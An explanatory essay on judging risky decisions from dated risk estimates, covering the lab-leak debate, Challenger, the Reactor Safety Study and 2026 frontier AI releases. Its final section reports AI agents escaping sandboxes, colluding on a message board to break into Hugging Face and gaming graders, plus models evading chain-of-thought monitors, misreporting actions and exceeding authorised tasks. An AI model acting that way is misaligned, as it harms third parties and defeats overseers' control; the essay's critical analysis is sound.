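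Hart, who favours the laboratory explanation, quotes an intelligence memo from the same month in *The Lab-Leak Memos*. The FBI and the Department of Energy also leaned towards a research accident, with moderate and low confidence respectively. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still thought natural contact with an animal more likely. According to an earlier memo, information that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would help determine its origin. When ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates American intelligence, released the memos, it listed seven other agencies that had withheld passages, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* adds that the agencies were still planning a panel of outside experts.

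Published scientific work tends to favour a natural origin. The earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and samples from its stalls contained genetic traces of both the virus and animals that can catch it. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied information the group had requested.

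Some official statements go much further than this evidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as COVID-19's true origin. In June 2026 the US intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents under the ODNI title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, accusing Anthony Fauci, former head of the US infectious disease institute, of suppressing the truth. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) reports that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the intelligence agencies had reached no definitive conclusion. Fauci has denied misleading Congress and says that both origins remain plausible, though he leans towards a natural one.

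### What a confirmed origin should change

People who believe the virus leaked from a laboratory can cite the pandemic as proof that officials should never have funded gain-of-function research, while people who believe it had a natural origin can cite the pandemic as proof that the world needed more of that research. Both groups would be judging the research by a cause they have not established. Residents would make the same mistake if the estate beside the chemical plant had burned down and investigators could not tell whether the vessel had burst or a gas main had exploded. Those who suspected the vessel would blame the director for the deaths, and those who suspected the gas main might say her critics had worried about the wrong thing.

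A confirmed answer would still be useful for estimating future risks. Suppose laboratories doing comparable work had accumulated 300 laboratory-years by the end of 2019, and a reader considered two of the critics' estimates of the annual risk per laboratory, 0.1% and 0.01%, equally likely. The chance that this research had caused at least one pandemic by then would be 26% at the higher estimate and 3% at the lower one.

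| What investigators establish | Probability that the higher figure is right |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% |
| Laboratory origin | 90% |
| Natural origin | 43% |
| Still disputed, with a 21% chance of a laboratory origin | 53% |

A confirmed laboratory origin would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but a confirmed natural origin would be only weak evidence for the lower one, because even at the higher figure the laboratories would probably not have caused a pandemic by then. By the rule of three, 300 laboratory-years without a pandemic exclude only a risk above 1% a year, ten times the higher figure. A reader who shares the specialists' average view should barely have changed their estimate of the risk since 2019. The exact numbers depend on the guess of 300 laboratory-years, but a laboratory origin would be stronger evidence than a natural one regardless of that guess.

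If COVID-19 came from a laboratory and the infected worker went unnoticed, Fouchier's factor of 100 for quarantine would look far too generous for laboratories in general. His figure for Rotterdam would be less affected if the accident had happened under weaker containment. He had already argued along these lines about the 1977 influenza epidemic, which some people trace to a laboratory, saying that researchers then worked with limited precautions. That is a fair defence of his figure for Rotterdam, but an estimate for all laboratories has to include the careless ones.

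Wherever the virus came from, COVID-19's death toll should affect estimates of how many people a lab-caused pandemic could kill. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is within the Gryphon report's range and near the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's. One coronavirus provides some, though limited, evidence about an altered flu virus.

"Laboratory origin" could also mean several things. A worker might have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats or growing the virus in a laboratory. That would raise the estimated risk of handling natural viruses, the baseline in Gryphon's comparison, without showing that altering them adds risk. The 2026 policy's ban on dangerous gain-of-function research would probably not cover such work, although its ban on funding research in countries of concern might. If the virus had instead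 come from an experiment that made it more transmissible, the case against those experiments would be much stronger.

None of these findings would show whether officials decided well in 2011 or 2017, because the officials did not know what would happen in Wuhan. But an investigation that confirmed a laboratory accident would probably also uncover inspection reports, grant files and warnings from staff, and these could justify a different judgment of the officials who had read them.

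## Risk estimates written down before the event

Inspection reports and staff warnings help people judge a past gamble because they were written before anyone knew the outcome. The most useful document of this kind is a dated risk estimate, written before the act, that states how likely harm is and why.

A signed and dated memo about the cracked vessel would correct hindsight bias and stop the director from claiming that nobody told her of the risk. To correct outcome bias as well, a judge can give the memo to people who have not heard what happened and ask them whether the plant should run. The company can also write down what risk it would accept and for what benefit, which commits it to a standard before the result can influence its judgment.

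A useful estimate defines the event precisely, such as a burst within 30 days that kills somebody outside the fence. It gives a range as well as a best guess, because a single figure may not show a disagreement like the one among the plant's engineers. It explains the reasoning so that others can look for mistakes. The Los Alamos report on igniting the air explained its reasoning but gave no probability, and Compton's estimate of three in a million came without an explanation. The estimate should also record who disagreed, what the alternatives would cost, and what finding would change it, such as a scan showing that the crack had grown.

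### The space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

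The engineers also had better reasons for their estimates. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had reviewed the records of nearly 2,900 rocket launches and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that very careful inspection might lower the rate to just below 1 in 100. In February 1985 NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Anyone who read this at the time could have seen that it was not evidence, because carrying a crew does not make a rocket reliable.

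NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA director who remembered the official risk estimate before the Challenger accident as 1 in 10,000, so the table also includes that figure.

| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
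|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |

Someone who had been 99.9% sure of the managers' figure, and had thought the engineers' figure was the only alternative, should now be more than 99% sure of the engineers'. The comparison is slightly unfair because Feynman seems to have collected many of the engineers' figures during the investigation, after a shuttle had been lost. Hindsight could have made those estimates more pessimistic, though it could not have changed the launch records that Ullian counted.

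Feynman also explained how safe flights had misled NASA. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals that closed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Officials treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge that carries its normal load but cracks a third of the way through a beam. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He wrote that in Russian roulette "the fact that the first shot got off safely is little comfort for ...".

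By the bound used earlier, the 24 safe flights before Challenger ruled out only a risk above about 12% per flight. A later NASA analysis, reported by the space-history website collectSPACE, used thirty years of experience to estimate that the risk had been nearly that high, at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. At those odds, the chance that the first 24 flights would all return was about 7%.

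The engineers' 1 in 100 was therefore also too optimistic, but a figure calculated with knowledge of both accidents is a poor standard for judging what people could have known. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, took a similar NASA analysis and removed what only the accidents had revealed. They found the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50, twice the engineers' figure and 2,000 times the managers'.

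According to *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. The risk dropped in steps after accidents exposed those causes.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, an estimate of the risks of American nuclear power plants by a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reactors of the type they studied had run for a combined total of only about 200 years, and no core had melted. By the rule of three, that record left open a core melt risk of up to 1.5% per reactor per year. To arrive at a lower figure, the team had to calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, pipes, valves and people.

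Reactor risk analysts used event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to its possible causes. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then save the core. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. If a fire or a maintenance error also disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000, the core melts about eleven times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and leaving it out of the tree makes the estimated risk too low.

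Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and said their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. They admitted that nobody could prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. They declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable, which they thought a broader part of society should decide. Their summary was less modest, comparing the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people with the chance that a meteorite would do so.

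The NRC then asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because the study had often used cautious values and had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, but had also treated common-cause failures inadequately. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall figure as reliable. A letter from an NRC lawyer also named Lewis (1979) encloses that statement.

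Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's figure implied about a 1% chance that a core would melt at some American plant in the three and a half years since publication. The study had nevertheless named small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the danger, and both occurred at Three Mile Island, as the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock points out in *The Reactor Safety Study*. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation neglected these findings. But Benjamin and colleagues blame the melt mainly on poor control-room instruments, which Rasmussen's team had left out of the study.

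Comparing the forecast with the worldwide record requires deciding what to count. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five cases of core damage, apparently depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 count separately. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives ten core melts, many of them at early experimental reactors. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists three "significant accidents".

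| Source | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | Over 20,000 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* | 3 to 5 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | About 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| *Reactor Safety Study* (forecast) | | | 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 |

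Benjamin and colleagues count three melts in 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the study's forecast of 1 in 20,000 and just inside its range. If the forecast had been right, the chance of three or more melts in that time would have been about 4%. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study that draws on work by the electricity industry's research institute, had argued that the study's figures could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, a limit the observed rate has now reached.

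Rasmussen's team studied only American plants, and the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a very different design. At the study's estimated rate, about 100 American reactors running for forty years would have an expected 0.2 core melts and an 18% chance of at least one. One has occurred, so the forecast may have been roughly right for the plants it described.

The Reactor Safety Study's claim to have left out nothing important looks doubtful. The study concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk of nuclear power, but Lewis and colleagues wrote in 1978 that they were unconvinced. In 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami that followed it caused the meltdowns at Fukushima.

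### How well people estimate rare events

People often overestimate rare dangers that make the news. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that Americans overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes and underestimated deaths from common ones such as strokes.

Experts judging their own machines tend to make the opposite mistake. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 poll that asked experts how likely a reactor accident was in which the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. They estimated around one in a million per reactor-year, though the officials who published the figure admitted that nobody would ever know the exact value. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactive material within about 15,000 reactor-years of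 operation, a rate roughly 130 times the estimate. The accidents and reactor designs differed from those in the poll, but these differences can't easily explain a gap that large.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for a pattern in these errors. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of the world's 4,378 space launches failed. For several rockets, they compared the early failure rate with the rate that known faults could explain. The early rate was about ten times the explained rate for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers had built in a great hurry, and about three times the explained rate for the American Atlas. The two rates were about equal for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket.

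Researchers have concluded that when a technology is new and its builders are under pressure, unknown and underappreciated risks are commonly four or five times as large as the known ones. If an assessment of such a machine finds a risk of 1 in 1,000, it is sensible to assume about 1 in 200. The multiplier is rough, since it comes mostly from a few space programmes, but using it is better than assuming that the assessment covers every risk.

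### Accountability for process and for results

Whether writing down a risk estimate improves judgment depends on who will read it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that people think most critically about their own reasoning when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience. The audience's views must be unknown to them, and it must care about accuracy and how they reached the judgment. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

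In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, business students invested in one of two beers, learned that their choice was doing badly, and then decided how much more to invest. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided put less extra money into the failing beer than students who expected to be judged on their results.

This supports judging people by process, but following a process can become a ritual. Shefali Patil, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017) that people answerable for their process followed the usual practice more closely than people answerable for results. So which system works better depends on how good the usual practice is. NASA's officials had to justify each shuttle launch at a formal review, but their colleagues wanted to launch too, and Feynman found that the standards gradually loosened.

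For rare disasters, judging by results is the worse system, even though it discourages procedures that serve no purpose. A director who was judged only by results and ran the cracked vessel would still receive her bonus nine times out of ten.

### Objections and remedies

The people who write risk estimates often want the project to go ahead. Feynman suspected that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding. Wellock writes that some officials behind the *Reactor Safety Study* wanted to prove that reactors were safe. Critics can make the same complaint about the risk reports that AI developers publish.

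The obvious remedy is to have independent authors write the estimates, provided they have a reason to look for mistakes. Feynman's example was the shuttle's flight software, which one group wrote and a separate group tested as a hostile customer would. He thought this was the best safety work he saw at NASA. When the NRC published a draft successor to the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1989, it ordered a peer review, a step it had handled badly for the original study.

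People can also adjust a risk estimate, or the standard it has to meet, until it permits what they want to do. NASA's original rule let an engine part fly only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When inspectors found cracked turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, although it did not know how much earlier the cracks had begun. Setting the standard before anyone calculates the risk, and keeping every dated version of the standard and the estimate, would let readers see when either changed.

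A third objection is that estimates leave out argument failure, the chance that the reasoning itself is wrong. Lewis and colleagues held that no fault tree can be complete. An explicit margin, like the one Benjamin and colleagues propose, is a partial remedy. Printing dissent is another, because the dissenter may have noticed something the authors missed. Frank von Hippel, a physicist and one of the seven reviewers, doubted in a footnote to their summary that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established. The footnote let readers see that the favourable verdict on the method was not unanimous.

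One rare event is not enough to judge whether an estimate was good. NASA's managers put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at its Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, but even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 26% chance that this would not happen in 135 flights.

Feynman made more progress by using engine failures on the test stand. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. Since each engine runs for 500 seconds per mission, that is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Not every serious engine failure would destroy a shuttle, but the managers' figure was clearly too low.

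Pooling estimates helps in the same way. An office that has issued 1,000 estimates of 1 in 1,000 should expect about one failure. If five occur, either its estimates are too low or it has had the kind of bad luck that happens about 1 time in 270.

### Judging a past gamble from its documents

Suppose a harbour authority let a ship unload liquefied gas beside a town while the pier's fire pumps were broken. Nothing went wrong, and the harbour master later called it the best decision of his career. A historian with the file could work through the case as follows.

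| Step | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Set aside every paper written after the act | The harbour master's memoir and a newspaper's praise |
| Find the estimate, its date and its author | 2 March, safety officer: a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 chance of a fire that kills 100 people |
| Look for dissent | 3 March, pump engineer: 1 in 500, because the hoses are old |
| Price the alternative | Four days' wait for new pumps, at $60,000 in ship hire |
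| Ask who bore the risk and whether they agreed | The townspeople, whom nobody told |
| Check what was supposed to change the decision | The officer's condition: wait if any hose leaks in the test |
| Check whether it did | 4 March, test log: two of six hoses leaked, and the crew unloaded that night with all six |

The safety officer's estimate implied an expected toll of 0.001 to 0.005 deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding that risk was worth $10,000 to $50,000, less than the cost of waiting. The engineer's estimate implied 0.2 deaths, which made waiting worth $2 million. By the evening of 4 March, the leaking hoses had made the engineer's estimate much more believable, and the condition the officer had set required a delay. The decision was therefore bad, and the town should have had a say in it.

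The historian should read the memoir only after that. Even by the engineer's estimate, the ship would have unloaded safely 499 times in 500, so she can learn almost nothing from the harbour master's success. If the log had shown six sound hoses, she should have called the decision reasonable even if the ship had burned, though not the failure to tell the town.

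## System cards, incident reports and the judging of frontier AI releases

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now publish much of the evidence a historian would want. They release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In 2026 they also published reports on accidents during testing. Readers can use these documents to judge a release by what its developer knew at the time, but many people judge releases by how they turned out.

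### The argument from the record

People have warned about dangerous models at least since OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the feared catastrophes have not happened. Anyone who predicts disaster before each release and is wrong each time ought to lose credibility. Developers also learn things from gradual release that they cannot learn from tests, because people use models in ways no tester imagined. On this argument, a company that waited for certainty would learn less and be no safer.

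OpenAI has long defended releasing models as a way to learn about them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a December 2026 news report, the company now argues that fixed tests cover only known risks in chosen settings, and that a model can recognise a test and adapt its answers to score well. OpenAI also found that some models obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, a difference nobody could have found from the tests alone.

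Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a narrower version of the argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argues from experience with its earlier models that the newer ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned in a way it hasn't noticed. (A misaligned model acts on aims that its developers did not intend.)

The record does count against extreme pessimism. If each release had carried a 30% chance of catastrophe, ten in a row would have passed without one only 3% of the time. It counts for much less in a dispute between smaller figures. Suppose one camp puts the risk at 1% per release and another at 5%. Ten uneventful releases favour the lower figure by only a small factor:

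0.99¹⁰ / 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 / 0.599 ≈ 1.5

A reader who began with even odds should now be 60% sure of the lower figure. That leaves a 40% chance that each release carries a 5% risk, and a risk that high would be intolerable if the outcome were a catastrophe.

Even this overstates what we can learn from the record, because it treats the ten releases as equally risky. If the risk instead started at 0.01% and doubled with each more capable model, the chance of ten uneventful releases would be about 90%, almost the same as if the risk had stayed at 1% throughout. But the eleventh release would carry a 10% risk instead of 1%. Anthropic acknowledges a similar possibility in its own assessment, listing as a limitation that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

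Some harms also take time to appear. If a model wrote a security flaw into widely used software, it might go unnoticed until a criminal exploited it. Other harms go unnoticed because nobody looks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and it began the review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Before the review, Anthropic would have counted those tests as uneventful.

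Finally, an absence of disasters may be due to luck, safeguards or both. Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Fable, the public one, has filters that block high-risk hacking and most biology tasks, while Mythos has looser filters and goes to vetted users. If nobody carries out a devastating attack with Fable, people who want to release the next model with fewer safeguards could not conclude from that alone that the filters were unnecessary.

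Learning by release works best for harms that are small, frequent and reversible. For example, a developer can loosen an overcautious filter after watching how people use a model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and considers the safeguards just as robust. Developers can't measure the risk of a catastrophe this way, because they would have to wait for several to happen.

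### What developers wrote before the releases of 2026

Four decisions in September 2026 left documents or public statements from the time.

| Decision | Risk the developer stated | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 widely and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users | Catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", raised from "very low" | METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research |
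| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" hacking ability, with safeguards that make severe harm unlikely enough for release | The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated attacks |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" | External testers examined its ability to speed up AI research |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Too likely to exceed its instructions and misreport its actions | None reported |

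Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model had the strongest hacking abilities of any the company had released. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one.

Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of the incidents that summer. The incidents were new evidence about how models behave, and Anthropic used them to revise the odds for its next decision, so this was not outcome bias. Restricting access to Mythos 5.1 was also sensible, since the company can withdraw it.

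The wording is harder to defend because readers cannot tell from "very low" and "low" whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reached findings on AI research consistent with Anthropic's, but that agreement does not help verify the misalignment estimate.

On the day Anthropic published its card, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its protections, and would at first let only a small group of testers use the advanced hacking abilities. It believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but gave no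 probability.

OpenAI's evidence came mainly from tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and there were no other safeguards, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other filters, so the real chance should be lower.

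OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This was a large improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI did not state. By the rule of three, 200 tests without an attempt would rule out only rates above 1.5%. If a developer launched 20,000 agents on similar tasks, as many as 300 might still attempt an attack.

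Two days later, OpenAI admitted a weakness in its second line of defence in its *Safety overview* (2026). This defence monitors a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it acts). Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that testers had usually instructed Astra to evade them, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall.

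If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Astra would attempt something seriously harmful, and monitors catch 99% of attempts, the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000. But if a model that made such an attempt would evade the monitors half the time, the risk is 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher. OpenAI's tests on ordinary tasks cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because the danger comes from the rare cases in which the model attempts harm and the monitors miss it.

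Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had stayed within its limits more often than Sol. Different test conditions may explain the disagreement, but it shows why a developer's own tests are not enough. Releasing Astra with restrictions was still far more careful than releasing it without them.

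Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, includes some unflattering results. In one set of tests, run without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Publishing such results at release makes a system card more useful later, because the company cannot claim afterwards that it had no warning.

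Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5's chemical and biological risks partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for designing new weapons. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but modest improvements can add up. Ten successive improvements of 20% would make a model about six times as capable. A developer therefore has to compare each model with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

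OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Weeks earlier OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so a good record for one version was a poor guide to how the next would behave.

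Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a good decision, since OpenAI loses mainly time and can release a corrected version later. But outsiders know the test results mostly from interviews, so they cannot easily tell how close the decision was. If the next version does no harm, some people will probably call the delay needless, although they could not tell from that version's record what the shelved one would have done.

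According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow time to improve security and alignment standards. Amodei said that no incident or well-founded concern had caused the delay.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It ran them as agents, which issue their own commands to carry out a task, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. It also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

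In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

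The break-in does not by itself show that OpenAI made a bad decision. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and even a careful company can be unlucky. But in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described what its staff had seen before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July incident did not know the significance of the messages |
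| 27 June | Agents using a shared software server as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of the server | OpenAI took the server offline and added restrictions |
| 7 July | No new finding reported | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

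Testing the models with safeguards off was defensible, because a developer cannot choose adequate protections without knowing what a model can do. Letting the test continue on 27 June is harder to defend, since responders had already traced the activity to agents misusing the server.

OpenAI's worst decision was restarting the tests on 7 July. It had blocked the routes it knew about, but agents had just taken over a server meant to help contain them. It did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the new tests, although it already used them on much of its other work.

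Agents had exceeded their access limits twice in the eight weeks since the first message appeared on the board, in late May and late June. At that rate, the chance of another breakout within a week could have been roughly estimated that day at about 22%, or 12% if the repairs had halved that rate. Most breakouts might do no harm outside the company, but OpenAI could have reduced the risk by waiting until monitors were in place. After the attack, it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

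The decision to restart would have been just as bad if the agents had reached the internet on 8 July and found nothing useful, but outsiders would probably never have heard of it. The breakouts of May and June were near misses. OpenAI's staff responded to the immediate technical problems but did not recognise the danger in the agents' cooperation.

Hindsight can also make the safeguards available at the time look better than they were. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the claim does not show that the July version would have caught the agents in time.

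OpenAI also described its own responsibility in two ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post that they "should" have, which is the wording the table supports.

Outsiders have not fully checked that table. METR says its team spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 agents' transcripts, but OpenAI's own investigation and its earlier training incidents were outside the scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators acknowledged that, while editing their report, they had considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stood by their conclusions. The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew before 7 July comes largely from OpenAI.

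ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, so a court may learn more. The state's attorney general calls the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and says the company puts growth before safety. The number of incidents would not prove the second claim, but internal messages about why staff kept the tests running might.

In August OpenAI said that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If this was one of the most severe alerts, the response broke the rule, even though the agent did no known damage.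 Detection was still much faster than in July, when OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack.

### Estimates and arguments made before release

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the safety case, one way to put a developer's reasoning on record before a release. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting, and safety-critical industries have long relied on them. A developer writing one has to explain why the system's test scores show that it is safe enough, not just list them.

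OpenAI says its new outside assessments complement its safety cases. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough for critics to know what evidence would count against it. The fourth matters especially for Astra, which can evade chain-of-thought monitors.

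In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the first four. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messaging system. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

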